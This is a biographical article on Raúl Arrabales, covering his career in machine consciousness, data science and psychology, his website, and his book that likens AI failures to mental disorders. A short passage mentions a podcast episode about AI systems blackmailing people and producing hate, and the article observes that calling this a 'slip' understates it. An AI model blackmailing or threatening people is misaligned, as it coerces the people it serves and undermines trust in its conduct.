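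Arrabales stayed connected to the BotPrize for a few years. His CV includes a research project on virtual characters, "Desafío BotPrize" (BotPrize Challenge), in 2013 and 2014, and the list of talks on his website, Conscious-Robots, includes a session on the 2014 contest.

### Comaware

Arrabales and Muñoz tried to turn the same idea into a business. Arrabales says he was co-founder and chief executive of Comaware from 2010 to 2012, and describes its purpose as developing new AI technology for "believable human-like behavior in artificial agents". Games were the obvious market. He was also interested in serious games, which are used for training or education, and spoke about them and artificial consciousness at a technology fair in October 2011.

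In 2011 the start-up's founders won the university contest of EOI, a Spanish business school. The prize was an €18,000 scholarship for a master's programme and a trip to Silicon Valley. The CV dates the win to March, while Conscious-Robots' press list, *Media Appearances*, dates the school's and the university's announcements to June. Arrabales took an executive MBA at EOI in 2011 and 2012, probably with that scholarship. In July 2011 the pair won a contest for business ideas at Carlos III, and in November Comaware was a runner-up for the madri+d prize for the best technology-based business idea.

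madri+d, a foundation that promotes science and technology in the Madrid region, confirms in its own records that Comaware was among the runners-up in its eighth awards. It also included Arrabales in a booklet of interviews with the winners. The headline of his interview was that universities should encourage entrepreneurship from the first years of a degree.

The madri+d and Carlos III prizes were both awarded for an idea. The CV's Comaware entry ends in 2012, with no mention of a product, a customer, a sale of the company or why it ended.

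### Into data science

Arrabales left Carlos III in the same year. From 2012 to 2014 he managed the digital technology area, including strategy and innovation, at U-tad, a Madrid college linked to Camilo José Cela University. He also taught technology to students of interactive product design. This work was still close to games, but from 2013 he also did research on MEMENTO, a project to build a cloud platform for storing and analysing big data.

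In 2014 he was academic director of MBIT School, which trains data specialists, and he lectured there until 2017. Also in 2014, he joined the consulting firm Altran as a solution manager for data science and analytics, serving clients in several industries. From 2015 to 2017 he managed large data analytics projects at Accenture. The work had little to do with consciousness. Companies wanted to use their data to learn about customers, sales or logistics, and his talks from these years have titles like "Big Data Analytics in Marketing".

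In 2017 he returned to start-ups as a partner and co-founder of Serendeepia Research, which developed products using machine learning. He stayed until 2021. His talks in 2019 included one at a data conference in Madrid on using AI against online harassment. In his CV, Arrabales Moreno also lists Serendeepia's acceptance by Y Combinator, the American start-up accelerator, under 2017 but with the date September 2018. The CV is the only source for this claim, and the inconsistent dates are a reason for caution.

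### Teaching

Arrabales also taught during nearly all of these jobs. He was an associate professor at ESIC, a business and marketing school, from 2015 to 2021. He taught machine learning there on a postgraduate programme in big data, and in 2020–21 a course on neuroscience applied to marketing. For 2017, his CV lists courses at more than half a dozen institutions, including deep learning at K-School and text analytics at the Afi School of Finance. He also reports winning a public competition for an associate professorship at Carlos III in 2017, although his list of jobs doesn't include that post.

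Arrabales helped to create the official master's in artificial intelligence at UNIR, an online university. In 2016–17 he designed the degree and wrote its study plan for ANECA, the agency that assesses Spanish degrees. He then taught cognitive neuroscience on the programme for four academic years.

His courses at IE University come closest to his old research. From 2019 to 2021 he taught artificial general intelligence, the goal of building a machine that can handle any intellectual task a person can. It was an unusual subject for a master's degree in business analytics. In 2023–24 he taught "Personality and Emotion for AI Design" to undergraduates in computer science and AI, and his CV lists a prize from the university for teaching excellence that year. Only the CV gives details of these courses, but his Gartner profile also lists six years at IE University.

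### Psychology and practice

In 2012, a year after his doctorate, Arrabales began an undergraduate degree in psychology at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. He studied there until 2017, specialising in clinical psychology. He then took a master's in the field at UNIR, where he was also teaching, and a postgraduate programme in coaching psychology at the Complutense University of Madrid.

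His practical training covered Gestalt, cognitive behavioural and systemic therapy in 2016 and 2017, and hypnotherapy in 2018. After a placement at a psychology practice in 2018 and 2019, he saw adult patients privately until 2021. During the Covid-19 pandemic he also worked for a psychological support service and volunteered with an association of psychologists. All of this comes from his CV, though Gartner's profile confirms the master's degree in psychology.

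Psicobōtica combined the two professions. The CV is unclear about when it began. It pairs the name with Serendeepia for 2017 to 2021, dates the website to 2019–20, and lists Arrabales as founder and chief executive in 2023 and 2024. The later entry probably marks when it became a main occupation, because an ESIC event had already introduced him as its founder in November 2020.

The CV describes the business only as generative AI applied to psychology, but his talks give a better idea of what he had in mind. In February 2020 he gave a talk called "My psychologist is an AI", and that June he spoke about psychological well-being at the insurer Mapfre. Conscious-Robots also announced a practical workshop with Psicobōtica for psychology postgraduates at Universidad Europea in March 2024. As with Comaware, the public record contains much clearer evidence of the idea than of any product or income.

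### From DataRobot to Gartner

Arrabales next worked for DataRobot, an American company whose software automates much of the work of building predictive models. From 2021 to 2023 he was a senior data scientist in pre-sales for southern Europe and emerging markets. People in that role show prospective customers what the software could do with their own problems. The job resembled the one he had held at nCUBE almost twenty years earlier.

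He left in 2023, when companies were rushing to adopt language models, and worked on Psicobōtica and as an independent adviser. Between April and August he took short courses on prompting, building applications with language models, and training them with human feedback. In 2024 he joined the digital services arm of the chemical company BASF, where he led a group of technical experts who advised the rest of the business on AI.

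Since 2025 he has been a senior director analyst at Gartner. The company's staff page, Gartner's *Raúl Arrabales*, places him in the team for technical professionals, where he helps clients with traditional AI, generative AI, language models and AI agents. The page also allows a partial check of the CV:

| Employer | Years and role in the CV | Gartner's page |
|---|---|---|
| U-tad | 2012–14, area manager | Not listed |
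| MBIT School | 2014–17, academic director, then lecturer | Not listed |
| Altran | 2014–15, solution manager | Only as Capgemini |
| Accenture | 2015–17, analytics senior manager | AI senior manager, 2 years |
| Serendeepia | 2017–21, partner and co-founder | Co-founder, 4 years |
| DataRobot | 2021–23, senior data scientist | Senior pre-sales data scientist, 2 years |
| Independent | 2023–24, senior AI adviser | Same title, 1 year |
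| Psicobōtica | 2023–24, founder and chief executive | Not listed |
| BASF | 2024–25, AI experts advisory lead | Same title, 1 year |

The two accounts agree, except that "analytics" becomes "AI" in the Accenture title. They are not independent, however, because Arrabales describes his role in the first person on the page, and its summary of his career closely resembles the one on his own site. The page is therefore good evidence that he works at Gartner and of what he does there, but much weaker evidence for his earlier jobs.

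Both accounts can also mislead readers about where he worked, because they list some employers under later owners' names. "Capgemini" refers to Altran, which Capgemini took over years after he left. "CommScope" refers to nCUBE and C-COR, and "Orange" refers to T-Online's Ya.com.

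## Conscious-robots.com and his public views

Arrabales founded Conscious-Robots.com in 2006, the year he returned to Carlos III, and has kept it through every job change since. In *What is Conscious-Robots.com?* he introduced it as a portal for scientific research on machine consciousness that would draw on many fields, "from philosophy to genetic programming".

### A portal for a small field

Much of the material was for researchers. Arrabales posted notices of conferences in Tucson, Toronto and Madrid, the contents of new issues of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, and profiles of people in the field. His guide *Finding papers about consciousness and robotics* listed publishers and bibliographic databases, and he indexed papers in his own database, MC-Papers. Newcomers could read short explanations of the main theories of consciousness, including those of Baars and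 Tononi, and ask questions in the forums.

The site also had a section for ConsScale. In *ConsScale. A Scale for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, Arrabales invited readers to rate their own robots or programs with an online calculator, without having to work through the formulas.

Conscious-Robots.com was also useful to programmers who used Microsoft's robotics software and were less interested in consciousness. Arrabales published a set of tools for them called CRUBOTS, short for Conscious-Robots.com Utilities for Robot Simulation. One tool simulated sonar, and another gave a simulated Pioneer robot its position, similar to the help he gave the exploring robot in his thesis. He described his maze simulator as "99% based" on earlier work for the same platform, and his control panel was a version of one by Trevor Taylor. According to the site's press list, the project joined Microsoft's robotics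 partners in January 2008.

In *Conscious-Robots Reloaded!*, a post from 2016, Arrabales counted almost a million page views and more than 200,000 users, or about 300 views a day over nine years. He wrote that people had called the site the "official unofficial site" of the research community, but that this was no great feat for "the only guy in town". The figures don't show how many people cared about machine consciousness, since an unknown share of the traffic went to the robotics pages.

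### Haikonen's reply to Doan

The site also gave researchers a place to answer one another. In late 2009, Arrabales published Trung Doan's article on Pentti Haikonen's architecture and invited Haikonen, who had hosted him at Nokia the year before, to comment on it.

Doan thought Haikonen's machine would count as conscious if the threshold were set lower than a human adult. He placed it at about six o'clock on the ConsScale chart, below young toddlers and possibly level with some animals. His main doubt was about the self. The machine might see people point at themselves and say "I", and might even recognise itself in a mirror, but Doan could not see how it would then come to know that the perceptions and emotions inside it were its own.

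Haikonen (2009), in *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan*, did not take up this problem, but he corrected Doan's account of pain. Doan had described built-in rules such as "Pain is Bad". Haikonen answered that pain in his machine is a reaction of the whole system. Signals from damage detectors can interrupt whatever the machine is doing, so that another activity can start and perhaps remove the cause. Apart from a few hardwired reactions, the machine has to learn how to respond to the damage. Pleasure instead sustains the current activity. Only someone simulating the machine on a computer would need to write rules.

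Haikonen then said that conscious processes differ from subconscious ones because they can be reported. He said his machine meets this criterion because each of its senses can pass its content to the others and to an outside observer. But his final criterion for consciousness was qualia. He had designed the hardware to meet what he assumed were the requirements for qualia, but he was sure that a software version would lack them.

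If Haikonen is right, no amount of development could have given CERA-CRANIUM experiences, because it was a program. The thesis instead assumes that consciousness is a process that any suitable hardware can run. In his reply, Haikonen did not explain why a circuit could have qualia when a program performing the same operations could not; he referred readers to a journal article for his treatment of qualia. The two remained on good terms despite the disagreement. In 2026 Arrabales announced Haikonen's forthcoming book, *Consciousness, Qualia and Robot Minds*, and wrote that he was "delighted and honored" to be credited in it.

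### From portal to personal site

By 2016 the old site was out of date, and Arrabales relaunched it as a blog. He moved most of the articles across but abandoned the forums, which held thousands of messages. Problems with the old publishing system had destroyed the Spanish ones, and most of the discussion of Microsoft's software was no longer useful.

Conscious-robots.com is now Arrabales's personal site, in English and Spanish, and its subjects have changed with his career. He has written there about machine learning without mathematics, reasoning models, grief after the death of an abuser, and alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own feelings. Machine consciousness still appears under his name on the home page, but the description below it is about helping organisations turn AI into "practical and responsible value".

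### Why build a conscious robot

Arrabales explained his motives most fully in his interview with Ana María Jaramillo, published in Spanish on 3 April 2009. He told her he hoped the ultimate goal of science was to understand human nature. By her account, he believed the best way to prove one understands something is to recreate it, so a conscious robot would be above all a test of a theory about people.

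The interview takes its title from his claim that "consciousness evolves besides genetics". He argued that human DNA does not contain enough information to specify all the connections in an adult brain, so the rest must come from development, social life and culture. In his view, a person with normal genes who grew up without any culture would seem "quite a stupid being" to us and would not have our kind of consciousness. The premise about DNA is sound, but the conclusion about consciousness needs more support. Genes can encode rules for growing a brain without listing its connections, and a child raised outside any culture might lack language and learning but still feel pain and see colours.

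His standard of success was surprisingly low. If he attributed inner states to a robot and inferred that it was conscious, that would be "mission accomplished". He compared a robot with a pet dog, whose owner probably credits it with experiences it does not have but still gets real comfort from it. He thought that if people could not tell a robotic dog from a living one, they would judge it equally conscious, whatever was going on inside it.

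This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the conversation. Arrabales had already complained that people see more in machines than is there, as when they say a computer is "thinking". He had also called inner experience the last frontier, because nobody could say whether a robot identical to a human would feel a kick in the leg or would be "like a zombie". By the pet-dog standard, a robot that only fooled its observers would succeed. ConsScale is stricter, since an evaluator must also examine the agent's design. The BotPrize is much closer to the standard he gave Jaramillo, because it depends entirely on what the judges believe.

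Jaramillo also asked whether the real danger was that robots would become fully autonomous. Arrabales said no, and distinguished autonomy from freedom. An autonomous robot can go to the shop by itself, while a free one can decide not to go. He thought designers had a responsibility to build robots that do not suffer from being limited to their assigned tasks. He said robots are "like slaves" but should feel nothing about it. A machine with free will would no longer be a tool and would acquire a new status, "like a person". He added that when two equally powerful species share an ecosystem, they compete and one wins. He called all this conjecture, but thought researchers should not neglect it.

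He was more relaxed about robots in ordinary life. He joked that he would never leave anyone alone with a robot of his own design, then said he would have no objection to a robot carer that worked as reliably as a dishwasher. He had also given a talk on domestic robots for a general audience at Carlos III in November 2008. In the abstract for *VIII Madrid Science Week* (2008), he predicted that their use in the home would spread "in the short term" and require higher cognitive abilities.

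On 12 November 2009, Arrabales gave a talk on the singularity in a bookshop. The announcement, *The Singularity. Could robots take over the world?* (2009), promised arguments for and against a radical social change brought about by technology, and a discussion of whether it is dangerous to build conscious machines, but it does not give his answer. That spring, when Jaramillo asked Arrabales whether he would live to see conscious machines, he had brought up the singularity himself and said that there was hope, "although I don't quite see it yet".

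### AI as a patient

After he trained as a psychologist, Arrabales began to describe AI systems in clinical terms. He gave a radio interview on "the pathologies of artificial minds" in June 2019 and published a book in Spanish on the idea in 2023. In the announcement, *The Mental Disorders of Artificial Intelligence (TMIA Book)*, he argued that collections of exaggerated success stories misrepresent AI, and that readers would learn more from AI's blunders. An English edition followed a year later.

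In *Mental Disorders in Artificial Intelligence (book)*, Arrabales (2024) calls himself an "artificial pessimist" who expects that whatever can go wrong in AI development will go wrong. He adds that he may only be projecting his own experience as a mediocre programmer. His serious reason is that all software has bugs, and larger programs are likely to have more. In one of his examples, a self-driving car mistakes a child in a Spider-Man costume for a red light and stops until the parents remove the child.

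The middle part of the book consists mainly of case histories under lightly disguised initials:

| Patient | System | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| TM | Microsoft's Twitter bot that turned racist and sexist | Defiant negativist disorder |
| CG | ChatGPT | Delusional disorder |
| AA | Image recognition for car insurance claims | Attention deficit disorder |
| SR | A robot that assists autistic children | Autism spectrum disorder |
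| RVC | A household robot | Coordination disorder |
| M | Marvin, presumably Douglas Adams's gloomy fictional robot | Major depressive disorder |
| PG | Perla, Arrabales's chatbot that screens people for depression | Artificial personality disorder |

Arrabales writes that AI "lacks consciousness and subjective experiences", and that genuinely feeling sadness or love requires consciousness. The diagnoses are therefore names for patterns of failure rather than claims that these systems suffer, much as "fear" and "curiosity" were names for rules in his thesis. They make the failures easy to remember, but they can suggest the wrong cause. A patient with a delusion clings to a false belief, while a chatbot may produce a false sentence because it is a likely continuation of the text. To fix this, a developer needs to know how the model works.

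One chapter reverses the comparison and considers simulating mental disorders in artificial minds to learn about human ones. This is the closest the book comes to his old research, in which he also built models in machines partly to understand people. In another respect, he seems to have moved away from that research. He now writes that intelligence varies along several dimensions and that measuring it by "a single number" is reductive. ConsScale rated consciousness-related skills rather than intelligence, but its CQS was also a single number.

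The podcast covers similar topics with more jokes. In *Iria y Raúl*, Arrabales talks without a script to Iria, whom he introduces in *Podcast* as an AI "with plenty of charisma". In April 2025 they discussed whether people should be polite to machines and, a day later, whether an AI could pass for a human. The ninth episode, a 28-minute one from 10 July 2025, deals with blackmail and hate from AI systems, and its Spanish title translates as "AI without brakes: blackmail, hate and other algorithmic slips". "Slips" is a mild word for blackmail, and the book also tends to treat bad behaviour as malfunction. Arrabales says that all his public speaking on AI since July 2025 has been at Gartner.

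There is no known statement of his position on AI regulation, on existential risk (the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future), or on the moral status of today's AI systems. His remarks to Jaramillo about free robots and competing species come closest, but they concern machines that did not exist. He has discussed these subjects in public, though the available headlines and titles are not enough to establish his position. The press list includes a January 2018 interview on whether robots should have the same rights and obligations as people, and a December 2017 interview with the headline that machine learning will not create machines more intelligent than us. *Invited Talks* also lists a 2019 lecture, "And Machines will Rule the World", whose subtitle mentions both "disillusions" and challenges.

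### Back to the hard problem

In 2026 Arrabales returned to machine consciousness with *Should We Solve Access Consciousness Before the Hard Problem?* He writes that he "stepped away" from research on the subject about fifteen years earlier, but doesn't say why. That would be around 2011, the year of his doctorate, although his CV lists a BotPrize project until 2014. He says that access consciousness, the subject of most of his work, "was never my ultimate destination".

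He first sets out the case for explaining access before experience, which is that scientists can experiment on access. In binocular rivalry, for instance, each eye receives a different image and the person sees first one and then the other, although the images stay the same. Researchers can record what changes in the brain when the perception changes, and they have found repeatable signs of conscious access, such as activity spreading widely across the cortex. They can also ask questions with testable answers, such as why a person can report one stimulus and not another.

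Supporters of this approach also appeal to history. Biologists worked out much about heredity before anyone discovered the role of DNA, and engineers built aircraft before the theory of aerodynamics was complete. Once scientists understand access well enough, the hard problem may even stop seeming separate.

Critics reply that explaining access is different from explaining experience. Arrabales imagines a future neuroscientist who can predict every report, decision and brain state of a person seeing red, but who could still ask why there is something it is like to see red. The example resembles Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Critics also worry that research on report and memory explains the effects of consciousness but not consciousness itself. Experimenters usually rely on people's reports to decide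 what those people consciously saw, so some of the brain activity they find may come from the act of reporting.

The historical argument is weaker than the experimental one. The discovery of DNA explained more about what biologists had already been studying, the inheritance of traits. The two sides disagree about whether experience is related to access in that way, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

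Arrabales ends up with three possibilities:

- Explaining access is necessary for explaining experience but not sufficient, so the work provides a foundation and some further principle has to complete it.
- It is both necessary and sufficient, and nothing about experience will remain to be explained.
- It is neither, and research on access could turn out to be a "scientific detour".

He leaves out a fourth possibility, that explaining access would be sufficient but not necessary. He also moves between asking whether every experience comes with access, in people and in machines, and asking whether a complete theory of access would explain why there is any experience. The answer to the first question could be yes and the answer to the second no.

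He does not choose between the three. He writes that there is no consensus, and that progress could mean either finding the principles from which experience emerges or discovering that present theories cannot supply them. He was readier to take a position in 2011, when the first hypothesis of his thesis was that researchers can study phenomenal consciousness in artificial systems. He also told engineers to leave the hard problem until they had solved the easy ones, a strategy he now presents as an open question.

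The essay does not withdraw the hypothesis, since a researcher can study experience in machines without knowing whether access explains it. If the second of the three possibilities is right, a sufficiently complete successor to his CERA-CRANIUM architecture would have experiences. But if the third is right, he could have improved the architecture's attention and shared workspaces indefinitely without getting closer to answering the question that drew him to the field.
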